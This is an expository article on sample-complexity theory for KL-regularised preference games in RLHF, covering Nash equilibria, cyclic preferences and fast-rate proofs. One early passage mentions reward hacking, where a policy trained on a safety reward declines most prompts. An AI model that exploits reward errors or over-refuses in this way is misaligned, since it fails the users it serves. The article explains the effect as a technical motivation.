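# Fast learning rates in KL-regularised preference games

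## What is a KL-regularised preference game?

A KL-regularised preference game is a mathematical model of training a language model on pairwise comparisons. Two players each submit a policy for answering prompts, a judge picks the better of their two answers, and each player is penalised for differing from a fixed starting model. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Researchers use the game because human preferences can be cyclic (people may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A), and no set of scores for the answers can reproduce a cycle. The game's solution is a policy that, after penalties, does at least as well on average as any opponent. Since October 2025, several groups have proved that a learner can find this solution from far fewer comparisons than earlier guarantees required.

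### Training on a reward

In this literature, a prompt is a context x, a response is an action a, and a language model is a policy π, which assigns a probability π(a|x) to each response a for each prompt x. Training starts from a reference policy π₀, typically the model produced by supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The formulas below apply to each prompt separately and are averaged over prompts at the end, so they mostly omit x.

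The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Theoretical Analysis of Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) breaks it into three steps. Developers first collect comparisons, in which a judge sees two responses to one prompt and marks the better one. They then fit a reward model, which gives each response a single score r(a), and finally train the policy to produce high-scoring responses. Developers collect comparisons because annotators find it easier to compare answers than to grade them (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*).

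Fitting a score to comparisons requires an assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

The probability that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of winning. If one reward is higher by 1, that response has a 73% chance. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea.

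The policy does not simply maximise this reward. Its training objective is

average reward under π − KL(π‖π₀)/η, where KL(π‖π₀) = Σₐ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a)).

The divergence is zero when π equals π₀ and grows as π moves away from π₀. If the reference policy gives two responses 50% each and the trained policy gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.37. The penalty is the divergence divided by η, so a larger η means a weaker penalty. In this example, the penalty is about 0.37 units of reward at η = 1 and 0.037 at η = 10.

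Ye and colleagues give practical reasons for the penalty. Developers often fit the reward model to responses sampled from π₀, and its scores are reliable only near those responses. Optimising a policy hard against an imperfect score exploits the score's errors, which is called reward hacking. For instance, a policy trained on a "safety reward" tends to decline to answer most prompts. The penalty limits this by keeping the policy close to π₀. It also keeps the policy random, as a generative model should be, whereas maximising the reward alone would make it always give one top-scoring response.

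### Preferences that run in a circle

Even with only three responses and three judges, there are preferences that no reward function can represent. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which every judge has a consistent ranking. From best to worst, the first judge ranks the responses C, A, B; the second ranks them B, C, A; and the third ranks them A, B, C. If a judge is picked at random, A beats B with probability 2/3, since the first and third judges prefer A. B also beats C with probability 2/3, and C beats A with the same probability.

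A reward for these preferences would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. The Bradley–Terry model equates the logarithm of the odds that a beats b with r(a) − r(b), and those differences add up to zero around the circle. The true log-odds are log 2 at each step and add up to about 2.08, so the errors of any fit must also add up to that much, however much data is used.

How often this happens is less clear. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, write that real human judgments often violate transitivity, the rule that if a beats b and b beats c then a beats c. Munos and colleagues treat the consistency of individuals as a long-running research question, but their example does not depend on the answer, because the circle appears only when the judges' votes are pooled. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical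 Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences if and only if they contain no such circle, called a Condorcet cycle. They also prove that with three or more judges, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. This second theorem assumes rankings drawn from a random model, of which uniformly random rankings are a special case, so it does not measure how often real annotators produce cycles. A single cycle among thousands of responses may also involve only answers that no sensible model would give.

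Bradley–Terry can also fail when preferences contain no cycle. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. The odds are 1.5 to 1 in each comparison, so the model implies odds of 2.25 to 1 for A over C, or a 69% win rate. If judges prefer A to C only 60% of the time, the model cannot fit all three win rates, even though the preferences are transitive.

The general preference model drops the reward. It is a function P that gives, for each prompt and each pair of responses, the probability that a judge prefers one to the other, subject only to

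P(a beats b) + P(b beats a) = 1.

Bradley–Terry is the special case in which a reward generates P. The condition on P implies that the preference margin, P(a beats b) − 1/2, changes sign when the two responses are swapped. Later proofs rely heavily on this property, called skew-symmetry, which also implies that any response ties with itself. The same holds for policies. If P(π₁ beats π₂) denotes the probability that a response drawn from π₁ beats one drawn independently from π₂, then P(π beats π) = 1/2 for every π.

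### From preferences to a game

Without a reward, there may be no best response. In the circle above, a policy that always answers A loses two times in three to one that always answers C. A policy that picks A, B and C with equal probability wins half the time against any policy. In 2015, Miroslav Dudík and colleagues proposed this kind of solution for a problem in which a learner chooses between pairs of options, and called it a von Neumann winner. Munos and colleagues applied the idea to language models and called it Nash learning from human feedback. The learner looks for the policy whose worst-case win probability is highest. This policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies, meaning that neither player can gain by changing its policy alone.

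Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium also treats a divided population better. They consider three groups of judges of nearly equal size, whose pooled preferences form a cycle, and change the group sizes slightly. The policy that maximises the fitted reward jumps from always giving one response to always giving another, while the equilibrium probabilities change only slightly. This contrast is starkest without a KL penalty, because with one the reward-maximising policy also changes smoothly.

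The KL-regularised preference game adds the penalty for both players:

J(π₁, π₂) = P(π₁ beats π₂) − KL(π₁‖π₀)/η + KL(π₂‖π₀)/η

Player 1 maximises J and player 2 minimises it. A player's divergence lowers its own payoff and raises its opponent's. Swapping the players changes the payoff from J to 1 − J, so their interests are exactly opposed, and subtracting 1/2 from each player's payoff makes the game strictly zero-sum.

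Papers write this payoff in several ways, and the differences affect constants. Munos and colleagues call the penalty strength τ and Tiapkin and colleagues call it β, both of which correspond to 1/η. In *Beyond Pessimism*, Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026) let payoffs range over [−1, 1]. Doubling the win probability and subtracting 1 gives a payoff on that scale, and a value of η there is equivalent to 2η in the formula above. Ye and colleagues use the log-odds of winning as the payoff. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, this payoff is r(a) − r(b), so the game separates into two reward problems, one for each player.

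When the payoff is a win probability, that separation fails, and the game can have a different solution from reward maximisation even where a reward exists. Munos and colleagues give an example with rewards of 0, log 9 and log 2 for three responses, and restrict the learner to policies that use the first response twice as often as the second. Mixing the first two responses then gives the highest average reward, but always giving the third beats that mixture with probability 50/99. A strong KL penalty can impose nearly the same restriction. The regularised game is therefore a different objective from regularised reward maximisation, and a theorem about one does not automatically apply to the other.

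### One equilibrium, with a known value

The KL penalty guarantees that the game has exactly one equilibrium. When player 2's policy is fixed, the win probability is linear in π₁ and the divergence is strictly convex, so J is strictly concave in π₁ and exactly one policy maximises it. By the same reasoning, player 2 has exactly one best reply to any π₁. The minimax theorem shows that at least one equilibrium exists. In a zero-sum game, each player's equilibrium policies are best replies to every equilibrium policy of the other player. Two different equilibria would therefore give at least one player two best replies to the same policy, which is impossible. Munos and colleagues prove uniqueness differently, by comparing the gradients of the game at two arbitrary pairs of policies. The win probabilities cancel because P(a beats b) and P(b beats a) sum to 1, and only KL terms remain.

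If (π₁, π₂) is an equilibrium, then so is (π₂, π₁), because the players have mirror-image roles. The equilibrium is unique, so it must be symmetric, with both players using the same policy π⋆. When π⋆ plays against itself, it wins half the time and the two penalties cancel, so J(π⋆, π⋆) = 1/2.

This last fact holds whatever the preferences are. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, prove it for every estimate of the preferences that respects skew-symmetry, and *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) records the same value for every candidate model that its learner considers. The value of the game is therefore known before any comparisons are seen, and the learner only has to find the policy. In an ordinary reward problem, the best achievable value is also unknown.

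### The best response has a formula

Against a fixed opponent π₂, player 1 faces an ordinary reward problem in which the reward of a response is its average probability of beating π₂. The solution is

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(η · P(a beats π₂)),

where the sign ∝ means that the right-hand side must still be divided by its sum over all responses, Z, to make the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, call this policy π_f, with f(a) = P(a beats π₂), and substitute it into the definition of the divergence. For any policy π,

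average of f under π − KL(π‖π₀)/η = (log Z)/η − KL(π‖π_f)/η.

The first term on the right does not involve π. The second is largest, at zero, when π = π_f.

So the best-response policy reweights each response in the reference policy π₀ according to how often it wins. Wu and colleagues observe that, since win probabilities lie between 0 and 1, no response can become more than e^η times or less than e^(−η) times as likely as it was under π₀. At η = 1, those limits are about 2.7 and 0.37.

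At equilibrium each player is replying to π⋆ with π⋆, which gives

π⋆(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(η · P(a beats π⋆)).

If the formula used a reward instead of the win probability, it would give π⋆ directly. Because the win probability depends on π⋆, π⋆ appears on both sides and the equation must be solved for it. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, write the same equation using logits (log-probabilities up to a constant), where the equilibrium logits equal the reference logits plus η times the win probabilities against π⋆. They identify the solution as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept that economists introduced in 1995 for players who favour better options without always choosing the best.

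Suppose that, in the circle of three responses, the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and η = 6. Solving the equation numerically gives equilibrium probabilities of roughly 0.54, 0.16 and 0.30. C's probability rises because C beats A, which the reference policy favours, and B's falls because B loses to A. As η grows, the equilibrium approaches one third for each response, and as η falls towards zero, it returns to the reference policy. A Bradley–Terry reward fitted to equally many comparisons of each pair would give all three responses the same score, so training on it would leave the reference policy unchanged.

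### Measuring how far a policy is from equilibrium

The standard measure of error is the duality gap. In its one-sided form, which Tiapkin and colleagues state for exactly this game, it is

Gap(π) = 1/2 − min over π′ of J(π, π′).

An opponent who knows π picks the most damaging reply, and the gap is the amount by which the resulting payoff falls short of 1/2. It is never negative, because the opponent can always copy π and secure a payoff of exactly 1/2. It is zero only at π⋆. A policy is ε-optimal if its gap is at most ε. (Some papers add up the gaps of two separate players.)

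In the example, the reference policy has a gap of about 0.005. An opponent who always answered C would beat it 57% of the time, so without penalties the gap would be 0.067. With the penalty, always answering C is no longer the opponent's best reply, and the best reply gains far less. A small gap in the regularised game is therefore a weaker result than a gap of the same size in the game without penalties.

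Learning theorists study how the gap shrinks as data accumulate. In the offline setting, the learner receives a fixed set of n comparisons and returns one policy. The sample complexity is the number of comparisons that suffice to find an ε-optimal policy. In the online setting, in each round t = 1, …, T, the learner chooses a policy π_t and observes the outcome of a comparison. Its regret is the sum of the gaps, Gap(π₁) + … + Gap(π_T), where the subscripts now count rounds.

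A slow rate means an error of order 1/√n from n comparisons, or equivalently a sample complexity of order 1/ε², or regret of order √T. A fast rate means an error of order 1/n, a sample complexity of order 1/ε, or regret that grows like a power of log T. The online regret rates correspond to the offline error rates because regret divided by T is the average error per round. This average is 1/√T when regret is √T, and (log T)/T, which is 1/T up to a logarithmic factor, when regret is log T.

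| | Slow rate | Fast rate |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for ε = 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Comparisons for ε = 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Regret after 1,000,000 rounds | 1,000 | about 14 |

These figures set every constant to 1, but the constants in real bounds depend on η, the data and how rich a family of preference models the learner considers. At ε = 0.01, a fast-rate bound with a constant of 1,000 requires 100,000 comparisons, ten times as many as a slow-rate bound with a constant of 1. The fast-rate bound requires fewer comparisons once ε is small enough, but that may only happen at a higher accuracy than anyone needs.

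Without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning cannot beat the slow rate in the worst case. Wu and colleagues cite lower bounds of order √T for regret and 1/ε² for sample complexity. By early 2025, researchers had achieved regret of order log T and sample complexity of order 1/ε with the penalty when there was a reward to learn. For the game, the best guarantees were still the slow-rate ones from Ye and colleagues.

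### Comparisons and update steps

Tiapkin and colleagues define two separate measures of how hard it is to find the equilibrium. Sample complexity, the statistical measure, is the number of comparisons a learner needs to estimate the preferences well enough. Iteration complexity, the computational measure, is the number of update steps an algorithm needs to solve a game whose preferences are already known.

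They are easy to confuse, because both produce bounds that look alike. Munos and colleagues prove that their algorithm Nash-MD, which repeatedly nudges the current policy towards responses that beat a blend of itself and π₀, satisfies

KL(π⋆‖π_T) ≤ 8η²/(T + 1) after T updates.

This bound falls like 1/T, as a fast rate does, but T counts updates, and the proof assumes that P is known exactly. The bound drops to 0.01 after about 800 updates at η = 1 and about 80,000 at η = 10. These counts are unrelated to the number of human judgments needed to learn P.

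The reverse holds for much of the work on fast rates. Zhang and colleagues, for example, first analyse a learner that estimates the payoffs from data and then solves the estimated game exactly, and they state that this part of their analysis concerns only statistical efficiency. An exact solution is impractical for a language model, since computing even one best response requires a sum over every possible answer to the prompt. Practical methods approximate the equilibrium by self-play, in which the model trains against its own responses. Their error comes both from limited data and from updates that have not fully converged.

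## Why does a KL penalty give fast rates when there is a single learner?

With a single learner, a policy's score is its average reward minus its KL penalty. The best-response formula with reward r gives the policy with the highest score, π*(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(η r(a)). The learner does not know r, so it fits an estimate r̂ to data and uses π̂(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(η r̂(a)) instead. An error in r̂ shifts the policy by an amount roughly proportional to the error. Because the score is flat at its maximum, a small shift away from π* lowers the score only in proportion to the square of the shift. The squared error in r̂ shrinks like 1/n, so the loss in score does too, which is the fast rate.

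### From reward error to loss

Call the loss of a policy the amount by which its score falls short of the score of π*. By the identity behind the best-response formula, every policy's score equals a constant minus KL(π‖π*)/η. Therefore

loss of π = KL(π‖π*)/η.

This identity holds exactly for both good and bad policies. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) gives a short proof, with β in place of 1/η, and presents the identity as a special case of a 2022 result by O'Donoghue.

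To see how the loss depends on the reward error, let Δ(a) = r̂(a) − r(a) and introduce the error gradually. For each γ between 0 and 1, let π[γ] be the optimal policy for the reward r + γΔ, so that π[0] is π* and π[1] is π̂. Differentiating the loss of π[γ] gives

rate of change of the loss = η · γ · (variance of Δ under π[γ]).

The factor γ makes this rate zero at the start, where the policy is still optimal. Adding up the changes from γ = 0 to γ = 1 gives a total loss of at most η/2 times the largest variance along the way. A variance is never larger than the corresponding average square. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, use a slightly looser version:

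loss of π̂ ≤ η · (average of Δ² under π[γ]), for some γ between 0 and 1.

The remaining step is a standard bound on the squared error of the estimated reward. Suppose the learner has a list of N candidate reward functions, one of which is correct, and picks the one that best fits n noisy ratings by least squares. Its average squared error on responses like those in the data is then of order (log N)/n. If the error is also of this order under π[γ], the loss is of order η(log N)/n, and on the order of η(log N)/ε ratings are enough for a loss of ε. For an infinite class of candidates, N is the number of functions needed to approximate every member closely. Most theorems in this area assume that the class contains the true reward, though *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) studies classes that contain only an approximation to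 it.

### An example with two responses

Suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B 50% each. A's true reward is higher by d, but noisy ratings lead the learner to estimate that B's is higher by d. Without a penalty, the learner always gives B and loses d. With the penalty, it gives B somewhat more than half the time when it should have given B somewhat less than half the time, and its loss works out to

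d · tanh(ηd/2).

The function tanh(x) is close to x when x is small and levels off at 1 when x is large. The loss is therefore about ηd²/2 when ηd is small and about d when ηd is large. The table uses d = 1/√n because n ratings are too few to reliably detect a gap much smaller than that.

| Ratings n | Gap d | Loss at η = 1 | Loss at η = 100 | Loss with no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.0050 | 0.100 | 0.1 |
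| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.000050 | 0.0046 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.00000050 | 0.000050 | 0.001 |

At η = 1, collecting a hundred times as many ratings reduces the loss a hundredfold, compared with only tenfold without a penalty. At η = 100, the penalty makes almost no difference with 100 ratings, but the loss falls nearly a hundredfold between the last two rows.

Earlier analyses of the same penalised objective obtained only the slow rate. As Zhao and colleagues explain, those proofs bounded the loss by the average of the error Δ under π̂ minus its average under π*, dropping a further term that could only reduce the loss. They then bounded each average separately, at order 1/√n. But when the error is small, π̂ and π* are nearly the same, so the two averages nearly cancel. In the two-response example their difference is 2d · tanh(ηd/2), twice the loss, so bounding the difference directly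 would have preserved the fast rate.

### The data must be informative in the right place

The bound on the loss averages Δ² under π[γ], a policy that the learner never used to collect data. An estimate can fit the ratings of responses that are common in the data and still be badly wrong about responses that π[γ] favours. Every proof of a fast rate has to account for this difference between the data and π[γ].

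Zhao and colleagues deal with it by collecting data in two stages. They work with a contextual bandit, a model in which each prompt is a separate problem and the learner receives a noisy rating of the one response it gives. They measure the coverage of the reference policy π₀ by a number D². For any two candidate reward functions, the squared difference on any single response is at most D² times their average squared difference on responses from π₀. If rewards are linear in k features of the response, some reference policy has a D² of order k, but one that almost never gives some type of response may have a far larger D².

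In the first stage, the learner collects about η²D² ratings of responses from π₀, up to logarithmic factors. The average squared error is then about 1/(η²D²), so by the definition of D² the error on every single response is at most about 1/η. The policy formula multiplies errors by η before exponentiating them, so errors of this size change each response's probability by no more than a constant factor. In the second stage, the learner collects about η/ε ratings of responses from the policy it has just fitted. That policy is within a constant factor of π[γ], so these ratings are informative in the right place. Assuming that rewards lie in a fixed range, the total is of order

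max(η²D², η/ε) · log N.

With η = 10 and D² = 50, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the first stage needs 5,000 ratings. The second needs 1,000 for ε = 0.01 and 10,000 for ε = 0.001. Coverage therefore determines how many ratings are needed at moderate accuracy, but it stops mattering once ε is below 1/(ηD²), which is 0.002 here. The same paper also proves a bound under a different coverage condition, which limits how much more often a policy near π₀ can give any response than π₀ does. In that bound, the coverage coefficient multiplies η/ε at every accuracy.

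Zhao and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better. For η > 4 and ε < 1/256, every algorithm needs at least order min(η/ε, 1/ε²) · log N ratings on some problem. The first term is smaller when ε < 1/η, so with η = 1,000 the fast rate begins only at accuracies finer than 0.001. Their 1/ε guarantee was the first for KL-regularised contextual bandits, although Tiapkin and coauthors had proved one in 2023 for a learner that explores an environment freely and is judged only on its final policy.

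### Optimism

An online learner cannot rely on a well-chosen reference policy to cover everything, and every round of exploration adds to its regret. In *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) removed the coverage assumption by using optimism, a standard principle in bandit theory. After each round, the learner adds a bonus to each response's estimated reward, with larger bonuses for more uncertain estimates. It then plays the policy that is optimal for the inflated rewards, so it tries uncertain responses more often. Each bonus shrinks as ratings accumulate.

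With high probability, the inflated reward is at least as large as the true reward for every response, so Δ ≥ 0. As γ rises from 0 to 1, π[γ] shifts probability towards responses with larger Δ. Because Δ ≥ 0, these responses also have larger Δ², so the average of Δ² never falls. It is largest at γ = 1, where π[γ] is the policy the learner plays. The loss in each round is therefore at most η times the average squared error under that policy, which the learner also uses to gather its next rating.

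The regret is then at most a constant times η times the sum of the squared bonuses. If there is only one response to rate, its bonus after m ratings is about 1/√m. Over 1,000 rounds, the bonuses add up to about 62 and their squares to about 7.5. Over T rounds, the first sum grows like √T and the second like log T. Without the KL penalty, standard proofs must add up the bonuses rather than their squares, which gives the slow √T regret rate.

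With many related responses, a rating of one is also informative about others. The eluder dimension measures how long a learner can go on meeting responses about which its past data say little. Given the data so far, the uncertainty of a response is the largest disagreement about it between two candidate reward functions, divided by the square root of their total squared disagreement on past responses plus a small constant. It is large when two candidates agree on everything seen so far but disagree about the new response. The eluder dimension is the largest possible total, over any sequence of T prompts and responses, of the squared uncertainties, with each term capped at 1. For K unrelated responses to a single prompt, it is of order K log T. Writing E for the eluder dimension, Zhao and colleagues prove that

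regret after T rounds is of order η · E · log(NT).

The paper proves a similar logarithmic bound for multi-step tasks. For rich classes of reward functions, such as large neural networks, E may be so large that the bound is uninformative at any realistic T.

*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) shows that the learner can avoid both the bonus and the eluder dimension if the penalty is strong. The learner plays the optimal policy for its current estimate, which is called greedy sampling. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, each policy it plays gives every response at least e^(−2η) times the probability that π[γ] does. Every past round therefore provided some information about every response that matters now, so the squared error under π[γ] at round t is at most of order e^(2η)(log NT)/t. Summing over rounds gives regret of order η · e^(2η) · log T · log(NT).

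The factor e^(2η) is about 7 at η = 1 and about 22,000 at η = 5. The greedy bound is better than the optimistic one when e^(2η) log T is smaller than E, so it mostly helps when the penalty is strong and the reward class is rich. Wang and colleagues compared the two methods in a simulation with three prompts, three responses, five candidate reward functions and 5,000 rounds. Greedy sampling had much lower regret for small and moderate η, but optimism overtook it as η grew and the greedy learner began to settle on inferior responses. This small simulation illustrates the trade-off but gives little indication of the η at which optimism would overtake greedy sampling for a language model.

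### Pessimism

An offline learner cannot collect more ratings to check uncertain estimates, so its main danger is a response that appears only a few times in the dataset and happens to receive high ratings. An optimistic learner would favour that response. A pessimistic learner subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each estimated reward, so it favours a response only if there is good evidence that it is good.

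Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) show in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* that pessimism also solves the problem of π[γ] being unknown. With high probability, the reduced rewards are no larger than the true ones, so Δ ≤ 0 everywhere. Raising γ then shifts π[γ] towards responses with errors closer to zero, so the average of Δ² falls from its largest value at γ = 0, where π[γ] is π*. The dataset therefore needs to be informative only about the responses that the optimal policy gives. This condition is called single-policy coverage, in contrast to all-policy coverage, which requires the data to be informative about every response that any policy might give.

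The paper measures single-policy coverage with D*², the average over responses from π* of the same kind of ratio that defines D². For small ε, about η · D*² · (log N)/ε ratings suffice. D*² is never larger than D², and it can be much smaller when the responses that the reference policy rarely gives are also rare under π*.

The paper's lower bound uses a simpler measure of coverage, C, the largest ratio π*(a)/π₀(a) over all prompts and responses. If the reference policy gives some response 1% of the time and the optimal policy gives it 20% of the time, C is at least 20. Every algorithm needs at least order min(η/ε, 1/ε²) · C · log N ratings on some problem. Poor coverage therefore multiplies the number of ratings that offline learning needs, whereas with two-stage sampling it increases only the number needed in the first stage. With rewards between 0 and 1, C never exceeds e^η, so a strong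 penalty limits how bad coverage can be.

The two bounds use different measures of coverage and do not quite match. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) closes the gap for S prompts and A responses with unrelated rewards. Up to logarithmic factors, the best achievable loss is ηSAC/n once n exceeds about η²SAC, and √(SAC/n) for smaller datasets. Pessimism achieves both rates. With S = 10, A = 10 and C = 5, the faster rate begins at about 50,000 ratings when η = 10 and about 5 million when η = 100.

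Pessimism matters even more when the learner takes several steps. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) analyses Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action by repeated small updates, with and without pessimism. Both versions need order 1/ε samples, but the bound for the version without pessimism contains the factor e^(ηH(H+1)) for a task of H steps, which is about 160,000 at η = 1 and H = 3. The pessimistic version's bound has no exponential factor. These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that the version without pessimism is that much worse.

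Other penalties can produce the fast rate. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) proves a 1/ε rate for the penalty KL(π₀‖π), which reverses the order of the two policies. For a family of penalties that includes the χ² divergence but not KL, Zhao and colleagues prove that order 1/ε ratings suffice with no coverage condition and no pessimism. These penalties punish a policy more harshly than KL does for giving responses that are rare under π₀, so the learner has less need to know the rewards of those responses.

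### How strong must the penalty be?

The two-response formula also indicates when the fast rate should disappear. In a bandit with one prompt and K responses, a learner that tries each response about T/K times cannot detect reward gaps much smaller than √(K/T). The loss from a gap d changes from ηd² to d when ηd is about 1, which for the smallest detectable gap means η of about √(T/K). Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove that this is the right threshold, up to logarithmic factors. An optimistic learner has regret of order

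- ηK log²T when η is at most √(T/K)
- √(KT log T) when η is larger.

The second bound does not contain η, because such a weak penalty has almost no effect. The corresponding lower bounds are ηK log(T/(η²K)) and, up to a factor of log K, √(KT). For fixed η and K, the upper bound in the fast regime is larger than the lower bound by a factor of about log T, or about 14 at a million rounds. The paper conjectures that this gap arises because the upper bound must hold with high probability rather than on average.

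Proving the lower bound's factor of K in the fast regime required a new kind of hard problem. Standard lower bounds for bandits compare two problems that differ in the reward of a single response. Under a strong penalty towards a uniform reference policy, any good policy gives that response only about 1/K of the time, so misjudging it adds only about ηd²/K to the loss. Ji and colleagues instead make half of the responses uncertain, each with a reward of either 1/2 + d or 1/2 − d. At round t, they choose d to be about √(K/t), which is too small for the learner to have worked out most of these rewards. The mistakes add up to a loss of about ηK/t, and summing over rounds gives the logarithm. Because d has to change with t, the full proof spreads the rewards over a continuous range, so that one set of problems is hard at every round.

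A simulation also tested four responses over a million rounds, for which the threshold is η = 500. The regret for each η is the highest over many reward gaps. With no penalty, regret grew like √T. With η between 5 and 500, its growth slowed as the rounds went on, and slowed more for smaller η.

As in the game, low regret in the penalised problem is a weaker result than low regret without a penalty. If two responses have rewards of 1 and 0, the reference policy chooses each half the time, and η = 1, then the optimal policy chooses the better response only 73% of the time. A learner that plays this policy in every round has no penalised regret, yet its average reward is 0.27 lower than if it always chose the better response. A strong penalty therefore makes the problem easier partly by moving the optimal policy closer to the reference policy.

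### Ratings and comparisons

Most of these theorems assume that the learner observes noisy ratings of single responses. The basic argument also works for Bradley–Terry comparisons, which give information only about differences in reward. This is because the loss depends on the variance of Δ, which does not change if the estimate is too high by the same amount for every response.

| Method | Guarantee from direct ratings | Guarantee from Bradley–Terry comparisons |
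|---|---|---|
| Two-stage sampling (Zhao and colleagues, 2024) | max(η²D², η/ε) samples | the same, times e^B for rewards between 0 and B |
| Optimism, online (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) | regret ηE | regret min(ηE, √(ET)), proved by Wang and colleagues |
| Greedy sampling, online (Wang and colleagues) | regret η e^(2η) log T | the same order |
| Pessimism, offline (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) | ηD*²/ε samples | order 1/ε, with coverage redefined for pairs |

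The table leaves out log N and some other logarithmic factors. E in the comparison column is an eluder dimension defined on pairs of responses. Both papers by Ji and colleagues use only direct ratings. The 2025 paper on optimism also uses only direct ratings, but states without proof that its results extend readily to preferences.

The factor e^B arises because comparisons between very unequal responses provide little information. If one response's reward is higher by 5, it wins more than 99% of the time, and a learner needs many comparisons to distinguish a difference of 5 from a difference of 6. The factor is about 2.7 for B = 1 and about 22,000 for B = 10. Zhao and colleagues note that this factor is common in theoretical work on RLHF. They also prove a lower bound for learning from comparisons, which is of order min(η/ε, 1/ε²) · log N, the same as for ratings, and does not contain e^B.

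## Why did the single-learner argument not carry over directly to games?

The single-learner argument relies on a policy's loss being exactly KL(π‖π*)/η, where π* is a fixed policy, and on a formula that gives π* once the reward is known. Neither holds in a game. The duality gap compares a policy with a best response that changes with the policy, and no formula gives the equilibrium in terms of the preferences alone. Ye and colleagues published the first learning guarantees for this game in February 2024. Their proof avoids both difficulties, but it works equally well without the KL penalty, so it gave only the slow rate.

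### One error moves both players

Suppose a learner fits an estimate P̂ of the preferences and plays the equilibrium π̂ of the estimated game. An error in P̂ changes how often each response appears to win against a given opponent, just as an error in a reward would change the response's score. But the opponent also plays π̂, so the error changes the opponent too, which changes the win probabilities again. The single-learner proof follows the optimal policy as the error grows from zero to its full size, and its formula for the change in loss has no term for this feedback.

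In the circle of three responses, with reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and η = 6, the equilibrium gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.54, 0.16 and 0.30. Suppose the learner believes that A beats B 77% of the time instead of 67%, and knows the other two win rates exactly. If the opponent kept playing the true equilibrium, the learner would switch to about 0.59, 0.12 and 0.30. When both players adjust, the probabilities settle at about 0.55, 0.12 and 0.33. C becomes more common even though the learner made no error about C, because C does well against an opponent who plays A more and B less.

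This complication disappears when there are only two responses. If A beats B with probability 1/2 + d, then A's win probability exceeds B's by d against every opponent, so d acts like a difference in reward. The same holds with more responses if every preference margin is a difference between two scores, but cyclic preferences cannot be written that way.

Optimism and pessimism are also harder to use in games. They help a single learner because they give the error the same sign for every response. In a preference game, the probability that A beats B and the probability that B beats A must sum to 1. Estimates that are too low for every pair break this rule, and the value of the resulting game need not be 1/2. Ye and colleagues dealt with this by solving two games. They chose player 1's policy using a game with payoffs that are too low, and player 2's using a game with payoffs that are too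 high.

### The gap has a moving target

The single-learner identity still holds against a fixed opponent. Since π⋆ is the best response to itself, a policy π that plays against π⋆ falls short of 1/2 by exactly KL(π‖π⋆)/η. But the duality gap uses the most damaging opponent, and it can be much larger. In the circle example, with a uniform reference policy and η = 100, the equilibrium is also uniform. A policy that always answers A falls short by only 0.011 against the equilibrium, but by 0.167 against an opponent who nearly always answers C. A proof that bounds only the shortfall against π⋆ could therefore miss most of the gap.

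The correct replacement for the loss formula comes from looking at the opponent's choice. An opponent who copies π holds the payoff at 1/2, and the gap is what the opponent gains by switching to the best response, BR(π). By an identity for best responses that Zhang and colleagues prove,

Gap(π) = KL(π‖BR(π))/η.

BR(π) depends on both the true preferences and π, whereas a single learner's target depends only on the reward.

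Wu and colleagues describe the gap as difficult to analyse directly. The gap of π̂ is J(π⋆, π⋆) − J(π̂, BR(π̂)), and both players' policies differ between the two terms. Their proof starts by replacing J(π⋆, π⋆) with the best payoff that player 1 could get against BR(π̂), which is at least as large. Only player 1's policy then differs between the two terms, as in a reward problem.

### One-sided, two-sided and unregularised gaps

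When the two players use different policies π₁ and π₂, the two-sided gap adds up what each player's opponent could gain:

max over π of J(π, π₂) − min over π of J(π₁, π).

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues), the conference version of the 2024 paper, shows that symmetry splits the two-sided gap into Gap(π₁) + Gap(π₂). If both players use the same policy, the sum is twice the one-sided gap. If their policies differ, a one-sided bound for player 1 gives no information about player 2's policy. This matters in online learning, where many algorithms use player 2 only to collect informative comparisons.

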